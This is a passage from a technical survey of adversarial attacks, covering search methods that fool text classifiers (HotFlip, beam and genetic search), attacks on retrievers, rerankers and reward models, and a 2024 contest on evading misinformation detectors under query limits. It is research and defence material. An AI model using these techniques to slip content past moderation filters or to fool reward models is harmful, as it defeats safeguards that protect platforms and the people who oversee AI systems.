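where F is the share of examples on which the attack succeeded and D is the average size of the successful changes. An attack that always succeeded would score 0.961 with an average change of 0.002 and 0.976 with an average change of 0.0012. An attacker could therefore keep improving after fooling the network on every example.

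Stefanopoulos and Voskou ran 150 rounds, each with 20 parallel runs. The runs differed in where they started:

- One started from the original example.
- One started from the best result so far.
- Eight started from random mixtures of the original and the best result.
- Ten started from random mixtures of the original and a real example of the other class.

Each run raised the loss until the network misclassified the example, then reduced the size of the change. The attack kept the smallest successful change found for each example. After each round, every run had an even chance of continuing from where it had stopped or restarting from a new point of the same type. The attack chose step sizes at random from a range that shrank each round.

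The mixtures with the other class helped most with examples on which local gradients were a poor guide. The network classifies the real example of the other class correctly, so its prediction must change if the attacker moves far enough towards that example. The attack can then work back towards the original input to find a smaller change that still fools the network.

A single run of 50,000 steps scored 0.934. One round of the full method scored 0.956 with nearly the same computation, about 55,000 steps in total. This first round had no earlier failures to refine, so its advantage came from the varied starting points and step sizes.

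The 150 rounds raised the score to 0.9756, about 0.04 above the second-placed entry. The attack succeeded on every example within a few rounds. After that, the average change shrank from 0.002 to about 0.0012, mostly in the first 50 rounds.

Under a fixed size limit, smaller changes could have raised the success rate. For instance, at a limit of 0.0015, an example that first needed a change of 0.002 and later only 0.0012 would go from a failure to a success. Stefanopoulos and Voskou did not run the 150 rounds without starting from the best result, so the contest result doesn't show how much of this improvement came from doing so.

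## From pixels to words: searching over substitutions

A text model's input is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can refine a failed text, just like a failed image, but each step replaces a whole word or character, so the attacker needs a different way to choose it.

### Between one word and the next

A text model first turns each word into a list of numbers called a word vector, often with hundreds of entries. The rest of the network works on these vectors, so an attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each one. But turning a changed vector back into a word is difficult.

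Suppose word vectors had only two entries, with "funny" at (2.0, 1.0) and "amusing" at (2.6, 0.4), and suppose the gradient at "funny" is (0.25, −0.15). Moving each entry by 0.1 in the direction of its gradient's sign, as in BIM, gives (2.1, 0.9). No word has that vector, so the attacker can't send it to the model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes attackers who rounded such vectors to the nearest word vector. The nearest word to (2.1, 0.9) is still "funny", so an attacker who rounds after every small step returns to the original word each time.

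If the attacker instead keeps the unrounded vector and the signs stay the same, four steps lead to (2.4, 0.6), which is closer to "amusing". *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack based on this idea, called T-PGD. It hides one randomly chosen word, adds random noise to the word vectors, and then takes repeated gradient steps on the attacker's own copy of BERT, a widely used language model. After each step, it converts the altered internal state back into text using the part of BERT that learned to fill in missing words. If the text fails to fool the target, the attack continues from the altered vectors rather than the vectors of the words it just tried, so it keeps any partial progress towards other words.

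T-PGD queries the target only with texts that are more similar to the original than every text it has already queried. This saves queries, but each failure restricts the next attempt to a smaller overall change. Yuan and colleagues report that, on three datasets, T-PGD had a higher success rate and produced more fluent texts than earlier attacks.

### Scoring whole replacements

The other approach never leaves the vocabulary. *HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient only to estimate what each possible replacement would do. It represents a character as a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, containing a 1 for the character in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character a with character b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

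∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are those two entries. The same method works for words. With word vectors, the estimate is the gradient multiplied entry by entry with the difference between the two vectors, and added up. For "amusing" in place of "funny", this gives 0.25 × 0.6 + (−0.15) × (−0.6) = 0.24. If "comic" had the vector (1.0, 0.2), its estimate would be −0.13, and the attacker would try "amusing" first.

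According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), finding the replacement with the best estimate takes only one forward and one backward pass through the model. The estimate can be wrong because it treats the loss as linear, so *White-to-Black* (2019) describes a slower variant that uses gradients only to discard unpromising replacements and then runs the model on the rest.

*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) notes that HotFlip produces only a few successful examples with one or two replacements under strict constraints. An attacker who needs more replacements can apply the best estimated one to every word at once, which is the text version of FGSM, or make one replacement, compute a new gradient on the changed text and choose again, which corresponds to BIM.

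BIM's loop of changing the input, scoring it and checking the limit therefore also works for text, but its clipping does not, because a sentence whose meaning has changed too much has no obvious nearest permitted version. Attacks usually discard such a sentence and try another candidate. The attacker also cannot shorten a step that went too far, since there is no text halfway between "funny" and "amusing".

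The attacker must then search through combinations of substitutes. If each of 20 words has five possible substitutes, there are 6²⁰ − 1 altered texts, or about 3.7 quadrillion, too many for any attacker to try.

### Three searches on one sentence

Suppose a classifier labels the invented review "A warm and funny film with a strong cast" positive with 90% confidence. The attacker may replace at most two of four words, each of which has one substitute: "tender" for "warm", "amusing" for "funny", "solid" for "strong" and "picture" for "film". The attack succeeds if confidence in "positive" falls below 50%.

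| Replacements | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| tender | 70% |
| amusing | 84% |
| solid | 86% |
| picture | 91% |
| tender, amusing | 64% |
| tender, solid | 62% |
| tender, picture | 72% |
| amusing, solid | 41% |
| amusing, picture | 85% |
| solid, picture | 87% |

Greedy search tries each replacement on its own and keeps the best, here "tender". It then tries every second replacement on top of that one. The best result is "tender" with "solid" at 62%, and the attack fails because the attacker has reached the limit of two words. The search never tries the successful pair, "amusing" and "solid", because it does not undo a replacement. Running it again would give the same result, since the search has no randomness.

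Beam search keeps several candidates at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps "tender" at 70% confidence and "amusing" at 84%, extends both, and finds that "amusing" with "solid" lowers the confidence to 41%. Both words fail alone, and "amusing" leads to the better result even though it lowers the confidence less than "tender" does. But a beam can be too narrow. If "picture" had lowered the confidence to 80%, it would have replaced "amusing", and a beam of two would have missed the pair.

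A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates and combines them. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) tests a version in which the best candidate goes into the next round unchanged. Every other candidate in that round is a child of two parents, which the algorithm draws with probabilities proportional to one minus the confidence. If the population is "tender", "amusing" and "solid", these probabilities are 50%, 27% and 23%. The child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, then receives one more replacement if the limit permits.

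A child of "amusing" and "solid" has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both replacements, which would make the attack succeed immediately. It can also inherit one and gain the other through the extra replacement. Another run may produce mostly descendants of "tender" and fail for many rounds. Rerunning a genetic algorithm can therefore help, unlike rerunning greedy or beam search, and any comparison has to account for this.

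In this example, the attacker could have tried all ten altered texts, but a 20-word text with five substitutes per word has 4,750 possible pairs of replacements. Greedy search needs 195 queries to choose two replacements, and beam search with a width of two needs about 290, so both skip most of the pairs.

### When greedy search is provably good

Greedy search failed on the review because two replacements that looked weak separately were strong together. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) identified a condition that limits how much such combinations can matter.

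Let f(S) be the highest probability of the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. Adding a word to S never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word alone. The function is submodular if gains diminish, that is, if

f(X ∪ {w}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {w}) − f(Y)

whenever Y contains all the words in X and w is a word outside Y. Permission to change w must help at least as much early in the attack as it does later.

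If f is submodular and the attacker may change m words, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. At each step, changing the m best words as well would close the whole gap between the current gain and the largest one. Because gains diminish, the gains from changing each of those words alone in the current text add up to at least this gap. At least one of them therefore closes at least 1/m of it, and greedy search picks a word that does at least as well. After m rounds, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

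The invented review violates the condition because "solid" raises the probability of "negative" by 4 points on the original text but 43 points once "amusing" is in place. If the condition held, greedy search would be guaranteed at least 75% of the largest possible gain for two words. Here it gained only 28 of the possible 49 points, or 57%.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the score and doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. A drop of three-quarters of the 49 points would have left the classifier 53% confident in "positive", so the attack would still have failed.

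Lei and colleagues proved that only simplified forms of two kinds of text classifier meet the condition. The first is a network that scans the text in windows of several words. The proof requires that the windows do not overlap, that the weights on the network's final features are not negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. For this network, the proof requires that the memory be a single number, and it sets conditions on the weights and on how the network updates the memory. The recurrent network in their experiments had 512 memory units, so the theorem does not cover it. For classifiers in general, they showed that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

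They also compared three searches on a window-based classifier, each using the same substitutes and changing up to 20% of the words. The first chose all replacements from a single linear estimate. The second was a greedy search that used the model's actual output as the score. The third, their own, picked up to five words with the largest gradients in each round and tried combinations of substitutes for those words.

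| Search | News | Emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, one word at a time | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Combinations of up to five words | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The linear estimate's low success rate shows that the smoothness assumption transfers poorly to text. Lei and colleagues explain that the vectors of synonyms can be far apart, while a gradient is informative only near the point where it is computed.

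Trying combinations of replacements raised success by 11 to 20 points over greedy search and took about a quarter of the time. This large gain suggests that pairs like "amusing" and "solid" are common on real classifiers, though the two searches also differ in how they choose which words to consider.

### Ranking failures by label alone

All these searches need a score to rank failed candidates. If the target returns only a label, that score must come from something other than the target's confidence.

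Many label-only attacks avoid the problem by starting from a successful example. They replace words at random until the label changes, then restore original words or choose better substitutes to bring the text closer to the original. The winning entry in the particle-collision contest also worked back from successful examples. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, argue that starting from random replacements takes many queries and that the outcome depends heavily on the random start, and their attack starts from the original text instead.

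LimeAttack first estimates which words matter. It makes as many copies of the text as the text has words, hides random words in each copy, and gets the target model's label for each one. It then fits a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance score. Hiding a single word rarely changes the label, but comparing many copies shows which words' absence tends to coincide with a changed label.

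The attack then replaces words in order of importance, using beam search with a width of ten. It ranks the failed candidates by their similarity to the original text, then fills a third of the beam with the most similar, a third with the least similar and a third with random picks from the rest.

A candidate's distance from the original text is a poor guide to how close it is to fooling the model. Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing which candidates to keep when attacking BERT on film reviews, with a budget of 1,000 queries. Keeping only the least similar candidates gave a success rate of 31.5%, slightly below the 32.1% for random choice, while keeping only the most similar gave 35.8%. The mixture, which spreads the beam over different kinds of failed candidates, did best at 39.3%.

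Part of the mixture's advantage over random choice may come from its use of more queries, an average of 153 compared with 107. Extra queries can't explain all of the differences, because keeping the most similar candidates took 165 queries and succeeded less often than the mixture. Choosing which words to replace mattered about as much as the choice of candidates. When the attack replaced words in random order, the success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.1%, even though the attack used slightly more queries.

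### Equal search spaces

A new text attack often introduces a new search together with new rules about which substitutes it may use. If it succeeds more often, either could be the reason. Yoo and colleagues cite the comparison of TextFooler, a well-known attack, with an earlier genetic algorithm, in which the two used different filters on the altered texts. They therefore ran every search in each of three fixed search spaces, which differ in where the substitutes come from:

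- nearest neighbours among word vectors, with a minimum similarity between the two words and between the two texts;
- HowNet, a database of word meanings, with a minimum similarity between the texts;
- WordNet, a dictionary database that includes synonyms, also with a minimum similarity between the texts.

In all three, a substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and no search could change a word twice. The searches could query the model without limit and had access to its confidence. The table shows success rates against BERT on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

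| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word order | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The search in the first row deletes each word once to measure how much the confidence falls, then replaces words in a fixed order based on those drops. Particle swarm optimisation resembles a genetic algorithm, but each candidate also takes words from its own best earlier version and from the best candidate in the population.

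The choice of search space affected the success rate far more than the choice of search method. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of reviews in the strictest space and 93.2% in the loosest, while the best and worst methods in the table differed by at most 21 percentage points within any one space. Loosening an attack's constraints without saying so can therefore make its search method look much better than it is.

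Yoo and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of model, type of text and search space. The texts included short film reviews and pairs of sentences, and the models included an older recurrent network. Averaged over their results, beam search with a width of eight had a success rate 2.1 percentage points higher than greedy search, and it used between 1.6 and 6.8 times as many queries. Particle swarm search added another 1.2 points on average and, excluding one extreme case, used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the fifteen combinations, although it used more queries in eleven.

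These rates also give a minimum for the beam's success on the texts where greedy search failed. On the Yelp reviews in the table, this minimum is 5% for word vectors, 11% for WordNet and 35% for HowNet. Across all fifteen combinations, it ranges from 0.3% to 35%. The same calculation for undefended image classifiers gave well over 90% when an attack with many small steps followed one with a single large step. But this comparison is biased in favor of images, because greedy text search already refines its attack, whereas FGSM takes only one step.

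Comparing a fixed word order with greedy search is a closer parallel to comparing FGSM with BIM. The fixed order comes from measurements on the original text, whereas greedy search measures every remaining word again after each replacement. Greedy search's success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher on average. Some of that gain arises because the fixed order ranks words by the effect of deleting them, which differs from the effect of replacing them. Yoo and colleagues also tested a ranking that takes each word's best substitute into account, and greedy search beat it by only 1.5 points. So measuring again helps on text, but the original text already provides most of the useful information.

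The differences may be small because few successes remain to be found. On the sentence pairs, with substitutes drawn from word vectors, greedy search succeeded 19.8% of the time, the genetic algorithm 20.0%, and both beam search and the particle swarm 20.1%. Four such different searches are unlikely to reach nearly the same rate unless most of the remaining texts have no adversarial example among the allowed substitutions. Yoo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which would make greedy search nearly optimal. The results fit both explanations, and both can be true.

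Beam and greedy search also change fewer words than the fixed order. On reviews that every search attacked successfully in the word-vector space, beam search changed 3.2% of the words, greedy search 3.4% and the fixed order 6.9%. A stricter limit on the number of changed words would therefore hurt the fixed order most. However, the fixed order is often the better choice when few queries are allowed. On Yelp and film reviews, it succeeded more often at small query budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew.

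### Up to 512 steps against trained text models

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used a much larger beam search to attack models that score texts instead of labeling them. A retriever finds passages relevant to a query, a reranker reads query and passage together to improve the order, and a reward model rates a chatbot's answers. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or an answer that people rejected until it outscores the one they chose.

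At each step, the search makes 16 edited versions of each of its 16 current candidates and scores all 256. It keeps the best 16 for the next step, up to eight of which may come from the previous step. It stops when it succeeds or after 512 steps, so it can score about 131,000 texts in one attack.

The edits were of three kinds. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or repeat, delete or swap words. HotFlip edits use gradients to choose replacements. The third kind uses a language model to propose words that fit the context.

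Tamber and colleagues compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones. The adversarial training combined simple edits, HotFlip replacements, small changes to the word vectors and inserted text. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

| Model and edits | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
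| Retriever, simple edits | 99.7% (63) | 93.5% (163) |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 100% (16) | 100% (24) |
| Retriever, language model | 100% (34) | 100% (44) |
| Reranker, simple edits | 94.2% (122) | 80.8% (273) |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 97.9% (62) | 94.5% (151) |
| Reranker, language model | 93.8% (88) | 92.4% (116) |
| Reward model, simple edits | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
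| Reward model, language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

Adversarial training made every attack slower, but it substantially lowered the success rate of only some. Failures count as 512 steps, so the averages reflect both how often an attack fails and how long it takes when it succeeds. With failures excluded, HotFlip took about 73 steps per success against the reward model with ordinary training and about 140 with adversarial training. It also failed more often against the adversarially trained model.

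Training only on HotFlip replacements, at the highest strength tested, reduced HotFlip's success against the reward model further, from 95.3% to 42.0%. This is surprising because the training examples came from a single attack step, and in the 2016 image experiments such training gave little protection against multi-step attacks. The reward model's training penalised any edit that raised a text's score above that of the unedited version, which may have made each later edit less useful as well. The protection was narrow, however, since attacks using replacements proposed by a language model still succeeded 89.7% of the time against the same reward model.

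Tamber and colleagues warn that a weaker search would have made training look far more effective. They attacked retrievers with simple edits. A smaller search, using eight candidates, eight versions of each and at most 128 steps, succeeded in 72.2% of attacks on the ordinary retriever but only 9.3% on one strongly trained against such edits. The full search succeeded in 99.7% of attacks on the ordinary retriever and 78.0% on the trained one. Against the trained retriever, the full search must therefore have succeeded on at least 76% of the texts on which the smaller search failed.

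That is a high rate on survivors, but refinement is only one possible cause. The larger search kept more candidates, scored up to 16 times as many texts and could make four times as many successive edits. The edits did not have to preserve the text's meaning, so each extra step allowed a larger total change. Tamber and colleagues did not compare the beam search with random edits using the same number of queries and changes.

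Some of the successful attacks may not be errors by the model. In one of the paper's examples, the query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 113 replacements proposed by a language model, the passage ranks first, but by then its second half describes rats that crave coffee. The retriever may be correct to rank this passage above the original, because the edited text is closer to the topic.

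## Re-attacking the texts that survived: a contest on misinformation classifiers

When a social media platform's filter blocks a post, the author can edit it and try again. In 2024, six teams simulated such attacks in a contest on classifiers that detect misinformation. OpenFact, the winning team, developed an attack that retried each text it had failed on up to five times, and then ran a different attack on the remaining texts. This comes close to measuring how much further rounds help against texts that survived earlier ones, but each round also had looser limits than the one before.

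### Five kinds of text and three classifiers

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest, which used five kinds of text, each with a yes-or-no question for the classifier. The average lengths in the table come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025), which reused four of the five kinds.

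| Text | Question for the classifier | Training texts | Texts to attack | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Does the article come from a strongly partisan source? | 60,235 | 400 | 709 |
| Sentences from the news | Does the sentence contain propaganda? | 12,675 | 416 | 24 |
| Claims with evidence from Wikipedia | Does the evidence refute the claim? | 172,763 | 405 | 41 |
| Twitter threads | Is the thread spreading a rumour? | 8,694 | 415 | 320 |
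| Tweets about COVID-19 | Does the tweet support a known false claim? | 1,130 | 595 | – |

The teams attacked three classifiers for each kind of text: a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions), BERT, and a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. RoBERTa is a later model with a similar design to BERT's. The organisers trained it for one pass through the training texts, then attacked those texts with BERT-Attack, an existing word-substitution method. They then trained it for one more pass on the original texts and the successful adversarial examples. The teams first saw this classifier a week before the deadline.

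This training seems to have helped on only some tasks. BERT-Attack succeeded on 70% of the propaganda sentences against BERT and 32% against RoBERTa, but its success rates on the claims were similar, at 77% and 79%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this training may not explain the whole gap on propaganda.

Teams could see each classifier's probabilities and send unlimited queries. An attack counted as a success if it changed the classifier's label, even if that label had been wrong. The usual attack success rate excludes texts that the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

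### A score that can fall when success rises

The contest had no perturbation limit. Instead, the organisers ranked the teams by the BODEGA score, which penalises large changes:

score = (1 if the label changed, otherwise 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of characters

Both similarities run from 0 to 1. BLEURT, a language model trained to compare sentences, estimates similarity in meaning. To calculate character similarity, the number of single-character edits between the two texts is divided by the length of the longer text, and the result is subtracted from one. A team's score is the average over all the texts it attacked, and failures count as zero.

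An attack can succeed more often than another and still score lower. Suppose one attack changes the label of six texts out of ten, with similarities of 0.80 for meaning and 0.95 for characters. Each success scores 0.76, and the average over all ten texts is 0.46. Another attack changes nine labels, but with similarities of only 0.50 and 0.88. Each success scores 0.44, and the average is 0.40.

A second attack can't lower the average score if it runs only on the survivors and the attacker keeps the earlier successes. A survivor scores zero until its label changes, so even a clumsy success adds to the total. If the cruder attack changes the labels of three of the four remaining texts, the average rises from 0.46 to 0.59. The contest therefore rewarded teams for attacking survivors again with ever larger changes.

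Neither similarity guarantees that a text keeps its meaning. In one example from Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, BERT-Attack changes the year in the claim "hannah and her sisters is an american 1986 film" to 1987. This changes one character out of 47, so the character similarity is 0.98, but the claim is now false.

### OpenFact's rounds

Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, began with BERT-Attack, which hides each word in turn and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. It then replaces words, from most to least important, with ones BERT suggests for the same position, until the label changes or no words remain.

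OpenFact first loosened the settings, raising the number of suggestions per word from 36 to 72 and lowering the minimum score for a suggestion from 0.3 to 0.2. Averaged over the 15 combinations of text and classifier, success rose from 72% to 77%, and the number of queries per text rose from 449 to 672. The similarity of meaning fell by at most 0.01 in any combination.

They then changed how the attack ranks words. It now tries every suggested substitute for a word, instead of hiding the word, and records the largest change in the classifier's probabilities. The attack replaces the top-ranked word with its best substitute. If the label does not change, the attack runs up to five more iterations, each with more freedom.

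| Iteration | Words replaced | Suggestions per word | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | A filter excludes some substitutes, such as very common words |
| 1 | 2 | 36 | No filter |
| 2 | 3 | 72 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 108 | – |
| 4 | 5 | 144 | – |
| 5 | 6 or 7 | 180 | Punctuation marks and digits also count as substitutes |

The paper lists five word counts, from 3 to 7, for the four iterations from 2 to 5, so it is ambiguous about the last iteration. If all the iterations failed, OpenFact ran a genetic algorithm with a population of 40 instead of the default 20. They argue that a varied population can escape dead ends that trap a more rigid search.

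Lewoniewski and colleagues report results for the complete staged attack only on the claims. Each table cell lists the values for BERT, the BiLSTM and RoBERTa, in that order.

| Attack on the claims | Success | Similarity of meaning | Queries per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 78%, 86%, 79% | 0.72, 0.73, 0.73 | 146, 133, 162 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.55 |
| BERT-Attack with looser settings | 78%, 89%, 84% | 0.72, 0.72, 0.73 | 146, 183, 214 | 0.54, 0.62, 0.59 |
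| Iterations 0–5, then the genetic algorithm | 97%, 100%, 100% | – | – | 0.66, 0.71, 0.70 |

The first two rows are identical for BERT, down to the second decimal of the query count. Doubling the number of suggestions should have changed at least the number of queries, so one of these entries is probably a copying error.

With BERT as the classifier, the staged attack must have succeeded on at least 86% of the claims that survived the looser BERT-Attack. On the other two classifiers, it must have succeeded on practically all the survivors. The successful attacks do not seem to have been much cruder on average. Dividing the score by the success rate gives the average product of the two similarities, which went from 0.69 to 0.68 for BERT and from 0.70 to 0.71 for the BiLSTM, and stayed at 0.70 for RoBERTa. But this average covers all texts, and the new ranking may have produced better substitutions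 on easy claims, which could hide worse ones on the survivors.

OpenFact reported no query counts for the staged attack, but its new ranking needs many queries. A claim with its evidence has 41 words on average, so trying 36 suggestions for each word takes up to about 1,500 queries. That is about seven times as many as the looser BERT-Attack needed for its whole attack on RoBERTa. For a news article of 709 words, the ranking would take up to about 25,000 queries.

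### What each round started from

The paper does not state whether later iterations start from the original text or from the best failed candidate. But it says the iterations replace a certain number of words "in total", which suggests that each starts from the original text and replaces a longer list of words. The genetic algorithm is a separate attack, and nothing in the description suggests that it receives the failed candidates. The staged attack is therefore probably a series of restarts with looser limits.

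The difference may be small in practice. If the top-ranked word and its best substitute stay the same, iteration 1 will make the same replacement as iteration 0 before adding another. Refinement would help only if the attack also measured the second word's substitutes with the first replacement in place. A ranking made on the original text would miss pairs like "amusing" and "solid" in the invented film review, which have a strong effect only when replaced together.

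Repetition alone cannot explain the gain, because the attack also changed between iterations. Each iteration replaced at least one more word than the previous one. The first repeat also dropped the filter, later ones added more suggestions, and the last allowed punctuation and digits. A fair comparison would be a single attack that could replace seven words and use 180 suggestions per word, punctuation and digits from the start. Lewoniewski and colleagues did not run one, and they do not report how many texts each iteration successfully attacked.

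They also do not separate the effect of the iterations from that of the genetic algorithm. With its default population, a genetic algorithm alone succeeded on 79% of the claims against BERT. If its failures were unrelated to those of the looser BERT-Attack, about 5% of the claims (0.22 × 0.21) would survive both, for a combined success rate of 95%. The true combined rate is probably lower because some claims are hard for both attacks. Still, switching to a different method could explain much of the rise from 78% to 97%.

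The Palöri team did refine failed candidates. According to Przybyła and colleagues, its attack replaced one word and, if the label did not change, continued from the altered sentence that had most lowered the classifier's confidence. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98% of the claims with 103 queries per text, while BERT-Attack succeeded on 77% with 147. On Twitter threads, the two were nearly equal, at 45% and 44%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of refinement either. BERT-Attack also builds on its earlier replacements, and the two attacks choose words and substitutes differently. Palöri's successful claims also seem to have kept less of their meaning, with a BLEURT score of 0.66 compared with 0.73 for BERT-Attack.

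OpenFact won after replacing the staged attack with a greedy search over synonyms, followed by TextFooler on the texts that survived. On the claims, this combination had a lower success rate than the staged attack against all three classifiers but a higher score. Against BERT, the success rate fell from 97% to 94% while the score rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

OpenFact then tried CLARE, an attack that can insert words and merge neighbouring ones as well as replace them. CLARE succeeded on 98–100% of the claims and scored 0.79–0.80, without a second attack on the texts that survived. OpenFact used it for the claims, propaganda sentences and COVID-19 tweets, but kept the synonym search with TextFooler for the longer texts because CLARE was too slow on them. Their average score was 0.75, compared with 0.43 for BERT-Attack.

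### One wider search

The TextTrojaners team came second with an average score of 0.71. Their attack, BeamAttack, uses one wide beam search rather than a series of separate attacks (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024, *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*).

BeamAttack ranks the words by importance, starts with the highest-ranked one and uses a language model to find substitutes that fit the context. In each candidate text, it can replace the word, delete it or leave it unchanged. It keeps the candidates that most lower the probability of the original label, then moves to the next word. After the first success, it usually continues until ten candidates have changed the label, then returns the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original.

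The table compares BeamAttack with BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, using the organisers' figures. The last column gives BeamAttack's minimum success rate on the texts that survived BERT-Attack.

| Text | BERT-Attack: success (queries) | BeamAttack: success (queries) | Minimum on survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 79% (164) | 100% (499) | 100% |
| News articles | 67% (1,782) | 100% (4,597) | 100% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 68% (198) | 100% (6,491) | 100% |
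| Propaganda sentences | 32% (118) | 97% (10,287) | 96% |
| Twitter threads | 41% (952) | 87% (15,458) | 78% |

These gains are much larger than the one Yoo and colleagues measured. When they gave beam search and greedy search the same substitutes and constraints, beam search did better by an average of 2.1 percentage points. BeamAttack's substitutes only have to fit the context, and it can also delete words. Most of its advantage over BERT-Attack therefore probably comes from this wider choice of edits and the extra queries, rather than from keeping several candidates.

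In the team's own tests on 30 propaganda sentences, widening the beam did improve success and both similarities, but a beam of 100 needed 16,500 queries per sentence. With 100 candidates and 100 substitutes for each, a single step can take 10,000 queries, so this budget is enough to change only a few words. The team settled on a beam of 60 for these sentences.

On the claims, BeamAttack succeeded 100% of the time against every classifier and scored 0.76–0.82, compared with 0.66–0.71 for OpenFact's staged attack. Near-perfect success on these texts therefore did not require re-attacking the survivors. BeamAttack's scores are higher partly because it chooses the candidate with the highest BLEURT score, and the contest also uses BLEURT to measure how well meaning is preserved.

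### Human judges

For each team, the organisers sampled 100 attacks that had changed RoBERTa's label for a claim. Two annotators judged whether each attack had preserved the claim's meaning, and a third settled disagreements. The last column of the table is the product of the first two and estimates the share of all claims for which a team changed the label and kept the meaning.

| Team | Success | Meaning kept, among successes | Both |
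|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The two teams with the highest scores come last. SINAI replaced characters with lookalikes, such as l with 1, and MMU_NLP made similar replacements and also substituted some words. TurQUaz used a genetic algorithm to combine changes to characters and spaces. People can usually still understand text with such edits, although they may find it suspicious.

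Claims are an unusually strict test, because changing one name or date can make a claim false. The initial annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But the gap between 7–14% and 62–99% is far too large for annotator disagreement to explain.

OpenFact examined some of their own altered sentences and found the same problem. About half contained new false information, about a quarter reversed the original statement, and only about 15% fully kept its meaning. One alteration changed the claim that *Grease* did not have a soundtrack to a claim that it did. If the evidence mentions a soundtrack, the classifier should change its label from refuted to supported. The contest counts this as a successful attack, although the classifier has made no error.

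This makes the near-perfect success rates weaker evidence that few texts can survive repeated attacks. An attack that is allowed to turn a false claim into a true one can succeed on almost any text. Neither OpenFact nor the organisers report human judgements for the staged attack on its own, so it is unclear how many of its later successes preserved the text's meaning.

### Fifty queries per text

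Thousands of queries would also be hard to send to a real platform. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion estimate that social media sites let a user submit between 10 and 100 posts a day. At 100 a day, BeamAttack's average of 15,458 queries for a Twitter thread would take about five months. The three researchers therefore designed TREPAT, an attack for small query budgets, and usually allowed it 50 queries per text.

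TREPAT splits a text into short fragments and asks a language model to rephrase each one. A rephrased fragment often contains several changes, so TREPAT compares it with the original and separates them. In the paper's example, a sentence about food prices yields three edits: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". A beam search that keeps the five best candidates then tries the edits singly and in combination.

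If the edits run out before the label changes, TREPAT uses the language model to rephrase the best failed candidate and repeats the procedure. This is full refinement, using the classifier's confidence to choose which candidate to keep. A simpler version sends whole rephrasings to the classifier instead of splitting them into edits.

The table compares these attacks on BERT classifiers. The contest columns give the older attacks' results without a query limit. For the 50-query test, Przybyła and colleagues gave BeamAttack the narrowest settings its designers had considered.

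| Text (average words) | BERT-Attack, no limit | BeamAttack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | BeamAttack, 50 queries | TREPAT, small edits, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rephrasings, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences (24) | 70% | 99% | 35% | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| Claims (41) | 77% | 100% | 31% | 10% | 44% | 64% |
| Twitter threads (320) | 44% | 80% | 5% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
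| News articles (709) | 96% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

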